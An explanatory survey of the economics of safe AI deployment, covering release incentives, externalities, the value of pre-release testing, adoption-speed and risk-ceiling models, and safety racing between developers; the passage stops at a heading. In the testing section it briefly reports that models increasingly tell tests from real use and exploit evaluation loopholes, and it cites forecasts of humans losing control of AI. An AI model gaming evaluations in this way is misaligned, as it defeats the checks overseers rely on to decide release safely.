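# The Economics of Safe AI Deployment: Release Decisions, Shared Gains and the Cost of Testing

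## Three economic questions about putting powerful AI into use

The economics of safe AI deployment is a young field that studies the step between building a powerful AI system and putting it to use. Economists in the field ask how fast and on what conditions a developer should deploy such a system, who should receive the wealth it creates, and who has reason to pay for testing what it can do and how it affects people. Societies have faced similar choices about new drugs, oil revenue and product testing. AI is unusual in that one system might bring both enormous gains and enormous harm, and the company deciding what to do with it usually has rivals close behind.

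*Economics and AI Risk* (2023), a research agenda Charlotte Siegmann wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a company with a system far better than human experts at strategy, coding and manipulative persuasion. Siegmann asks whether the company should put the system into use, give it to a state, or give it to the United Nations. She takes the question from Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy and does not resolve it.

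Suppose the company can sell its system for a year before rivals catch up, making $10 billion in profit. Suppose also that releasing the system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster costing $2 trillion, and that the company owns $100 billion of assets, which is the most it could pay towards the damage.

Release is a bad bet for the world as a whole, because the expected loss is 1 percent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which is twice the gain. But the company's own expected loss is only 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it expects to come out $9 billion ahead. A careful, well-informed company could therefore favor release when the public opposes it, even if both agree on every number.

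### Transformative AI and deployment

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most human work. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal credit this definition to Karnofsky, who added that the change would come much faster than the earlier revolutions did.

Other definitions use different thresholds. In a background paper to the agenda, Siegmann defines the term as AI with the abilities of human experts that could automate a majority of the tasks in the 2020 economy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses it for AI that can eventually outperform people at every economically valuable task. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal later chose a threshold that statisticians could test, which is growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour,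 capital and other inputs combined) of at least three to five times the historical average. If that average were 1 percent a year, growth of 3 to 5 percent would cut the time productivity takes to double from about 70 years to between 14 and 23 years.

A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. It might have all the abilities Siegmann describes but not raise productivity, because its owner has not released it or because hospitals and law firms have not reorganised their work around it.

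As of December 2026, AI has not yet changed the economy on that scale, but its abilities are improving quickly. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI, and methods for testing and controlling it remain imperfect.

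Deployment means putting an AI system into use, as distinct from training it, and includes use inside the company that built it. A developer that uses its own model to write its software, for example, has deployed it. A company can release a model to a few customers, sell access with filters that block dangerous requests, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can run a copy. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, points out that publishing the weights ends all of the developer's continuing control, which makes it the hardest choice to reverse. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

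### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. In the example, $1.9 trillion of the $2 trillion disaster is an externality, because the company can pay for only the first $100 billion.

Siegmann sets out the parts of this calculation in a framework for judging ways of training AI. Training may produce a system that behaves in any of several ways, each with some probability p. Let S be what the system's owner gains from a given behaviour, O what everyone else gains or loses, and c the cost of training. The owner's expected net gain is the sum of p × S over the possible behaviours, minus c. The public's is the sum of p × (S + O), minus c. Because the owner has no financial reason to consider O, it goes ahead too readily when O is negative and does too little when O is positive, as with a system that speeds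 up medical research far beyond what its owner can charge for. An externality alone therefore doesn't show that companies deploy too fast; that depends on whether the harms to others outweigh the benefits to them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the race to develop powerful AI as a classic externality problem, because the winner takes the reward while many others share the danger. They find the same pattern among researchers within a laboratory, among laboratories within a country, and among countries.

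A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, so each user has a reason to let others pay for it. Knowledge about how to test AI is often a public good. Suppose a method for detecting dangerous abilities costs $30 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $10 million. Together they would save $100 million, but no developer would spend $30 million alone to save $10 million. A company that develops the method can stop others from using it for free by keeping it secret, but then the other nine have to reinvent it or go without.

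### From a monthly hazard to a probability

The example treated disaster as one throw of the dice on release day. Economists who study pace more often spread the danger over time, using a hazard: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. (Safety engineers use the word differently. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues a hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm.)

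Take a hazard of 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99. For a monthly hazard h and n months, the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

With h = 0.01 and n = 12, the probability of a catastrophe within twelve months is 1 − 0.886, or about 11 percent. Adding the twelve monthly risks would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because the first catastrophe can happen only once. The gap grows with time. At the same monthly hazard, the probability is 45 percent over five years, rather than 60, and 70 percent over ten years.

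The formula also shows that delay makes the first year of use safer only if the hazard falls in the meantime. If the company waits six months and the hazard is still 1 percent, the first year is as dangerous as it would have been without the delay. If it spends those months on work that halves the hazard, the first year's danger falls to about 6 percent. Much of the argument about pace is over whether waiting lowers the hazard enough to outweigh the benefits people go without in the meantime. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption may be best for society when harms are uncertain and adopters do not bear all of them.

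### How testing, haste and sharing connect

An evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes when used. It may be run by the developer or by a third-party evaluator, which is any body other than the developer. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations to make highly consequential decisions about release. An evaluation is therefore worth money to the extent that it improves such a decision.

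Suppose the company now has a perfect test that takes no time. Without the test, the best choice for the world is not to release the system, which yields no gain. With it, the company releases in the 99 cases out of 100 where the system is safe, for an average gain of $9.9 billion, so the test is worth $9.9 billion to the world. But the test is worth only $0.9 billion to the company, which expected $9 billion without it.

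Real tests miss some dangerous systems, and a test's value falls quickly as it misses more. A test that detected nine in ten dangerous systems would be worth about $7.9 billion to the world, but one that detected half would be worth nothing. Even after a system passed that weaker test, the remaining expected harm of $10 billion would slightly outweigh the gain. Missed detections matter because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The researchers also warn that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low.

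Tests also take time. Suppose a perfect test uses up two months of the company's one-year lead. The table shows the expected result in billions of dollars, first if the company keeps all the profit and then if it gives half away.

| Whose result | Release at once | Test for two months, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeping all profit | 9.0 | 8.25 |
| Company keeping half | 4.0 | 4.13 |
| The world as a whole | −10.0 | 8.25 |

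A company that keeps all the gains skips the test, but one that keeps half runs it, because each month of delay costs it half as much while a disaster would still wipe out all $100 billion of its assets. With these numbers, a company runs the test if it keeps less than about 57 percent. The amount a company keeps therefore affects how much it gains by rushing, as well as how much there is to share.

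Sharing profits does not necessarily make companies careful. The margin in the table is thin, and different numbers would reverse the result. If rivals were six months behind instead of twelve, two months of testing would cost a third of the $10 billion prize, and even the company keeping half would skip it. Keeping less of the profit also gives companies less reason to build useful systems, and recipients of the shared money, such as governments, may come to want early release.

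Sharing can also affect pace through politics. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* describes a chain in which growth from AI changes inequality, inequality changes how people vote, and votes change the incentives of the leaders who regulate AI. Regulation then affects the race between firms, and with it the chance of a catastrophe. Each link is plausible, but the chain is a guide for research and not an established finding.

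### The three questions in economists' research agendas

The preliminary version of Siegmann's agenda, dated August 2023, grouped the three questions under the heading "AI deployment", separate from the problems of developing and forecasting AI. Under safe deployment, Siegmann discusses only the problem facing the company. Under benefit sharing, Siegmann discusses how AI might shift income from workers to owners, and names proposals such as public wealth funds and the windfall clause (a company's promise to give away part of any extremely large profits).

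Under the topic "the economics of AI evaluations", Siegmann's summary mostly discusses how algorithms affect people, society and politics once in use. In one of her examples, software forecasts more crime in poor districts, so police send more officers there, and they arrest a larger share of poor cannabis users than of rich ones. The arrests then seem to confirm the forecast. No laboratory test of the software's accuracy would find this, since the effect arises only when police act on the output. Siegmann lists pre-release testing separately, among the technical research topics, because better tools would let people judge the value and risks of deploying a particular system. Both kinds of evaluation raise the question of who pays for the knowledge, since most of the people it protects are not the ones selling the system.

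The three questions map less neatly onto *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which names nine "Grand Challenges". A Japanese blog post, *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画* (2025), reprints the 21 questions beneath them. Release falls mainly under safety, where the economists ask how to balance the benefits of transformative AI against catastrophic and existential risks. It also falls partly under transition, where they ask how societies can prepare for sudden mass unemployment or system failures. Sharing falls under both income distribution and the concentration of power. None of the 21 questions is about testing. The closest line of inquiry, which Wladawsky-Berger lists from the same paper, is what economic incentives developers have to make safe systems.

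Economists have since begun to work on parts of the agenda. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* presents sixteen studies from a September 2025 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The last part of the volume covers topics from public finance in an AI economy to how much to invest in AI safety. The organisers asked contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what follows. The results depend on that assumption, so they provide little evidence about whether or when such AI will arrive.

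### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has data from an economy with transformative AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues give as the reason for relying on theory. Much of the argument about pace does rely on formal models. A model can show what follows from its assumptions and which assumption a conclusion depends on, as the 57 percent threshold does above, but it cannot show that the assumptions are true.

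Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. Researchers put people in a simplified race, or give households cash, and compare them with others who got different treatment, but the stakes are far lower than those for a company with a $10 billion product. Cost records show what developers and evaluators spent on real tests, which may be far from what the tests were worth. Case histories of past releases and pauses, or of funds that pay out oil money, show that an arrangement is possible and where it broke down, but rarely what would have happened otherwise. Surveys record what the public wants and what experts expect, though respondents have nothing at stake in their answers.

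AI keeps changing while researchers collect better evidence, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

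## Models of how fast to adopt a technology that may cause disaster

In the simplest models of adoption speed, one decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, chooses on behalf of everyone. The planner has no competitors and no profit motive, so whether haste or delay is best depends on the technology and what people can learn about it.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer every year but might kill everyone. While the AI runs, consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grows at a rate g, and humanity has a probability d of going extinct each year.

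To compare the two, Jones needs a price for life. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by g, and the expected loss of life is worth d × v, also as a share of consumption. The planner should therefore continue while d × v is smaller than g, and stop when

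v = g / d

With growth of 10 percent and an annual risk of 1 percent, the stopping point is v = 10. At the start v is 6, so the expected loss of life in the first year is worth 6 percent of consumption, while growth adds 10 percent. As people get richer, v rises because another dollar matters less to them while being alive matters as much as before. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

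If the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, then v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when ln c is 4 and consumption is about 55 times today's. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or 33 percent.

If the coefficient is 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. The planner stops after about 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of about 4 percent.

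| Annual risk of extinction | Logarithmic utility | Coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 40 years, 33 percent total risk | 4.5 years, 4 percent total risk |
| 1.5 percent | 6.7 years, 10 percent total risk | 0.9 years, 1 percent total risk |
| 2 percent | Never start | Never start |

The top and bottom rows are Jones's results, and the middle row comes from the same formulas. At an annual risk of 2 percent, g / d is 5, which is already below 6.

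A planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction if the annual risk is 1 percent, but never adopts the technology if the risk is 2 percent. Jones calls these two values "completely made up", and the range of expert opinion easily includes both, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to stop.

With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better, which explains why wealth alone may justify so little risk. In a second model, where all the danger comes at adoption, Jones finds that a planner with this coefficient would accept at most a 7 percent chance of extinction in return for immediate infinite consumption. For growth of 10 percent a year, the limit is about 5 percent.

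If the AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the 5 percent limit would rise to 29 percent. The limit rises because the planner is now weighing a risk to survival against a gain in survival, and that gain doesn't shrink as people get richer.

Jones's calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. The calculation also leaves out safety work that could lower d during a delay. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed the best answer, and that for some inputs pausing is better than not pausing.

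### Danger from standing still and danger from moving

In Jones's first model, a society that stops is safe from then on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that this is wrong if any dangerous technology already exists, because stopping leaves people with that technology and without any later inventions that would have made it safer.

Their argument depends on separating two kinds of danger, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. Step hazard comes from each advance to a higher level. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the second one transition risk.)

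Suppose today's technology carries a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe until researchers develop a defence, which takes 60 months at the present pace. Suppose also that developing the defence takes ten advances, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The monthly risk alone gives a 45 percent chance of catastrophe, and the ten advances raise the total to 55 percent. Doubling the pace halves the time at risk but not the number of advances, so the total falls to 40 percent.

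That assumes that hurrying does not make each step more dangerous. If it raised the danger of a step from 2 to 5 percent, the total would return to about 56 percent, and the faster path would have no advantage. The blog post *Strategy* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that when danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to grow, but the safest rate is still above zero as long as any state hazard exists.

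In a 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave a second reason why growth might lower risk: richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. Both reasons concern a speed-up of the whole economy, and they apply much less to speeding up AI while the research that protects people from it stays at its old pace.

### Waiting for news or learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that nobody knows whether a new technology will cause a disaster, whereas in the models so far the planner knows how large the danger is. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If there is a disaster, it happens at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

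In this model, society learns about the risk by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent probability that a disaster exists, and assume that if it does, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that an existing disaster has not arrived after 20 years is e^(−1), or 37 percent. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the probability that one exists falls to (0.2 × 0.37) / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8), or about 8 percent. After 40 years it is about 3 percent.

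The planner first switches the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others as confidence grows, so adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up. In the economists' example, half of the sectors that switch early would be stuck with the new technology after a disaster and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

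Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the counterintuitive result that a better technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so losses grow faster in a sector stuck with a faster-growing technology. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years of delay give up only a small part of it.

This result applies only to the more dangerous sectors, which wait longer with the faster technology. Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule and numbers imply that the least dangerous sectors switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one. They find that faster growth speeds up adoption when the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the discount rate of 4 percent, because a permanent loss growing by 3.8 percent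 a year shrinks very slowly when discounted at that rate. The total loss counts for 500 times its first-year size, compared with 83 times at a discount rate of 5 percent.

They also compare the planner with private firms. Firms that bear only part of the damage switch to the new technology too early, and sectors sometimes switch in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each sector. A cruder remedy is to keep the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed.

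Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions whether news of harm would arrive if nobody used the technology. Gans's model has two periods and assumes learning by doing, meaning that harm comes to light in the first period only to the extent that people use the AI.

In a simple example, an AI brings a benefit of 1 per period if everyone uses it, and does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 28 percent, and the planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. Each period of use is worth 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12 on average, so a planner who could learn nothing more about the risk would never adopt it.

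Now suppose that full use shows for certain whether the AI is harmful, and that the planner can withdraw it. The first period still loses 0.12 on average. But there is a 72 percent chance that the AI proves safe, which makes the second period worth 0.72 × 0.9, or 0.65. The planner should adopt it everywhere at once, as a trial. For a benefit b, a damage D and a weight w on the second period, the trial is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below

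(1 + w)b / (D + wb)

which here is 39 percent. Without learning, the limit would be 25 percent. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its own proof lead to a plus.)

If the planner cannot withdraw the AI, adopting it everywhere loses 0.23. The best choice is then to switch about 42 percent of uses to the AI. This gains only 0.03, which comes from learning something about the AI while limiting the loss. Irreversibility also makes optimistic planners more careful. If the chance of harm were 20 percent, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt the AI everywhere, but one who learns from use would start with about 69 percent of uses.

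Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", where researchers discover harms without any public use. Early adoption then teaches nothing extra, so learning is no reason to adopt sooner. If adoption is also irreversible, an optimistic planner should slow down, which is also Acemoglu and Lensman's result.

The two models therefore differ mainly on how people find out about harm, which is a factual question whose answer probably varies with the harm. Gans thinks laboratories work well when a product behaves the same way inside and outside them, as drugs mostly do. Laboratory tests can miss effects that arise only as people adapt. A new social media algorithm, for example, might do no harm in the short term but change people's behaviour more broadly once it is in wide use. Gans has in mind problems like misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to, but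 learning from use does not help when the first clear sign of a harm is a catastrophe.

Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn from using a technology early, and suggest that this could justify trying it in a few sectors. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model a related idea, beta testing, in which a developer learns from a very small release.

### Speed limits when the firm knows more than the regulator

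A regulator usually doesn't know how a company is learning or what it has found. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for rules that work tolerably well whatever the company learns. They judge each rule by its worst case, which is the result when the company learns in the way that harms society most.

The danger they identify is "weak optimism". Suppose society gains 10 from a full rollout if the product is safe and loses 30 if it is harmful, while the firm gains or loses 10 in the same cases. Society is better off stopping the rollout once the probability of harm passes 25 percent, but the firm will continue until it passes 50 percent. At 30 percent, the firm is confident enough to continue, and society loses 2 on average.

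An ordinary tax on each unit of development guards poorly against this. As long as no disaster happens, the firm's confidence can keep rising just enough for it to continue, even though continuing remains bad for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under such taxes society's worst-case loss has no limit. The best rule is a fixed fee with a hard quota, which lets the firm develop freely up to a certain level but no further.

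In that model the firm learns only by developing the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. The firm now decides in each period whether to scale up, knowing that it can never scale back down. It learns some facts by scaling up and others as time passes. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, because some side effects might show only after years of wide use.

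The best rule in this setting is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It forbids the firm to go faster, and charges the firm nothing for staying within the limit. The regulator adjusts the limit as it learns, raising it sooner after good news, and may freeze it after bad news.

The proof that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit has two parts. First, if the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee society more than that path is worth. Second, the speed limit never gives society less than that. A firm that goes as fast as the limit allows is following the regulator's own plan. A firm that goes slower must have learned something worrying or see a reason to wait for more news. Because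 the firm cares less about harm than society does, a worry that slows the firm is also a good reason for society to slow down.

With the earlier numbers, suppose the regulator believes there is a 20 percent chance of harm. It allows the rollout, which is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 to society on average. The firm's private tests might put the chance of harm at 0 half the time and 40 percent the other half. The firm then goes ahead either way, and society still gets 2 on average. If the tests instead put the chance at 0 two times in three and 60 percent one time in three, the firm stops in the bad case, and society's average rises to 6.7.

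The guarantee holds only on average. In the first version, half of all rollouts go ahead with a 40 percent chance of harm and an expected loss of 6 each, and the regulator never finds out.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask whether the regulator would stick to its rule. A ban until a fixed date might look sensible when a government announces it but seem pointless after two years of good news, and a company that expects the government to lift the ban early may plan for that. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would be at least as good against every kind of firm and better against at least one. The adaptive speed limit is time-consistent because at each date it equals what the regulator would choose with its current knowledge. Other rules with an equally good worst case add payments below the limit, and at some point the regulator would do better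 by changing them. With a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that has the best worst case over both what firms know and what they want.

The theorem assumes that a harmful technology also hurts the firm, though less than it hurts everyone else. The social media platform in Acemoglu and Lensman's example does not meet this assumption. A firm that profits whether or not the technology is harmful would scale up to the limit, so society would get the regulator's plan but would gain nothing from what the firm knows. The regulator also needs its own plan and a way to measure how far the firm has scaled up.

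### Counting the lives lost to delay

Waiting does fairly little harm in these models, since the main loss is output. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts deaths instead. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could cure most of what kills them. On this view, building it is like a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Waiting for a better surgeon may make the operation safer, but the patient could die if the wait is too long.

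People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97 percent.

Bostrom first compares launching the technology now with never launching it, then lets the danger fall over time as safety research advances. A year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than people's chance of dying during that year. If people have an average of forty years left to live, that chance is 2.5 percent. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a fifth each year. The best launch date is then a little over three years away, when the risk has fallen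 to about 10 percent. If the risk started at 5 percent, it would be best to launch at once.

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the danger starts out very high and safety work is slow. Very fast progress on safety favors an early launch because the danger is soon gone, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years of life generally lengthens the best delay, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. For many settings the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

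*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) examined the same trade-off earlier and reached a milder conclusion than Bostrom's: risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The conclusions differ partly because Binder weighed the risk of launching against other threats to humanity as a whole, while Bostrom weighs it against ordinary deaths.

The 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give 33 percent. The best delay also depends on the death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population and a third of the 2.5 percent in the example above. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but overstates deaths over the next few years. With a rate of 0.8 percent, the best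 delay in the example grows from three years to more than eight.

A deeper objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might live later, and if they count, even a small reduction in risk could be worth a long delay. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that counting only living people is not a stance to endorse all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible view. He also agreed that people care about things the calculation leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the world not ending. One critic in the same discussion expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration anyway.

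The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A healthy 20-year-old and a dying 80-year-old have very different reasons to take the risk, and neither can opt out if it is a risk to the whole species.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

Governments are more likely to set limits than to compute a best launch date. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed capping the risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1 percent a month. It has also warned against slowing down so much that a rival country catches up, which it thinks would take about a year if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a deadline for development. The model represents the rival only through the deadline.

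Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. That chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

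In the model, a developer divides its compute (the chips and electricity that run AI) between customers, capabilities research and safety research. Compute doubles every six months. Half of the danger comes from state hazard and half from step hazard, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. The ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

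Gan first calculates how much safety knowledge is needed to meet the ceiling. Without any, the final AI would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus a year's delay.

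There seems to be time to spare if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it were less than 57 percent as productive, the task would take more than 30 months and no policy could keep both promises. The true minimum is higher than 57 percent, because a developer that spent all its compute on safety for 30 months would never build the final AI.

Gan therefore proposes "learn-then-replay", a policy that could work in practice. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path exactly one year late. Because compute has quadrupled in the meantime, capability research that would have taken half of the developer's compute a year earlier now takes an eighth. The remaining seven-eighths goes to more safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.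 Between 57 and 69 percent, nobody knows whether any policy can keep them.

At the 69 percent level, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This slightly understates the benefit, because the 75 percent figure assumes fully productive safety research, and under that assumption learn-then-replay would leave a risk of only 2 percent.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small because compute and quality grow so fast that most of the value comes later. The model assumes this growth in compute and doesn't explain how a company with no sales for two and a half years would pay for it. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is fully productive, a milder version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce the loss to 4.1 percent of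 five-year value and leave a risk of 8 percent.

The ceiling alone offers much less protection. A constant hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, which is no better than full speed. The totals are low because safety research keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

Slowing down without learning anything can do harm. Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals would reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. In Gan's model, this would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because the developer would take the same steps but spend longer at each dangerous level.

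Gan's policy puts the pause at the beginning, while Bostrom would put it near the end. Gan tests the timing by starting a 12-month pause at different points. If knowledge gained from early models protects people just as well from later ones, pausing at the start is best. If half of that knowledge goes out of date and safety research also becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to pause is about nine months in. Even then, waiting lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. Whether Gan or Bostrom is right depends on how well safety methods carry over from one generation of AI to the next.

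These inputs are judgments and assumptions rather than measurements. The 75 and 40 percent figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan derives the productivity of safety research from them by treating the capped case as a 12-month pause at the start. On that basis, each month of ordinary safety work cuts all later danger by 8.3 percent. The even split between state and step hazard is also an assumption. Gan notes that other estimates of the risk are far lower. One group of forecasters puts it at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Starting from a lower figure leaves the 57 and 69 percent thresholds unchanged only if the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion.

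A regulator deciding what to promise most needs to know how productive safety research is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that today's models have made it far more productive than it was a few years ago, but nobody has yet measured how much a month of this research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

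## Models of rival developers who share one risk

Unlike a social planner, a company that waits to release a model can fall behind its rivals. If a catastrophe would hurt every company no matter which one caused it, much of the benefit of waiting also goes to those rivals. Economists study this situation as a game and look for its equilibria, the sets of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can still be worse for every player than an outcome they could have reached together.

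### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

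A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters. When μ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / μ = 1 / n, so

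s = μ / (e × n)

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, using the formulas for three levels of information.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
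| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Sharing the winner's prize would work much like lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to that idea.

More surprisingly, information also raises the risk. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes risks it would otherwise have avoided. When everything is public, the leading team's safety level can be no higher than Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because above that level the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

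Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. When μ is 6 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of later modelling, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development. It also warns against relying too much on any single model, including its own.

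### Firms that can respond to each other

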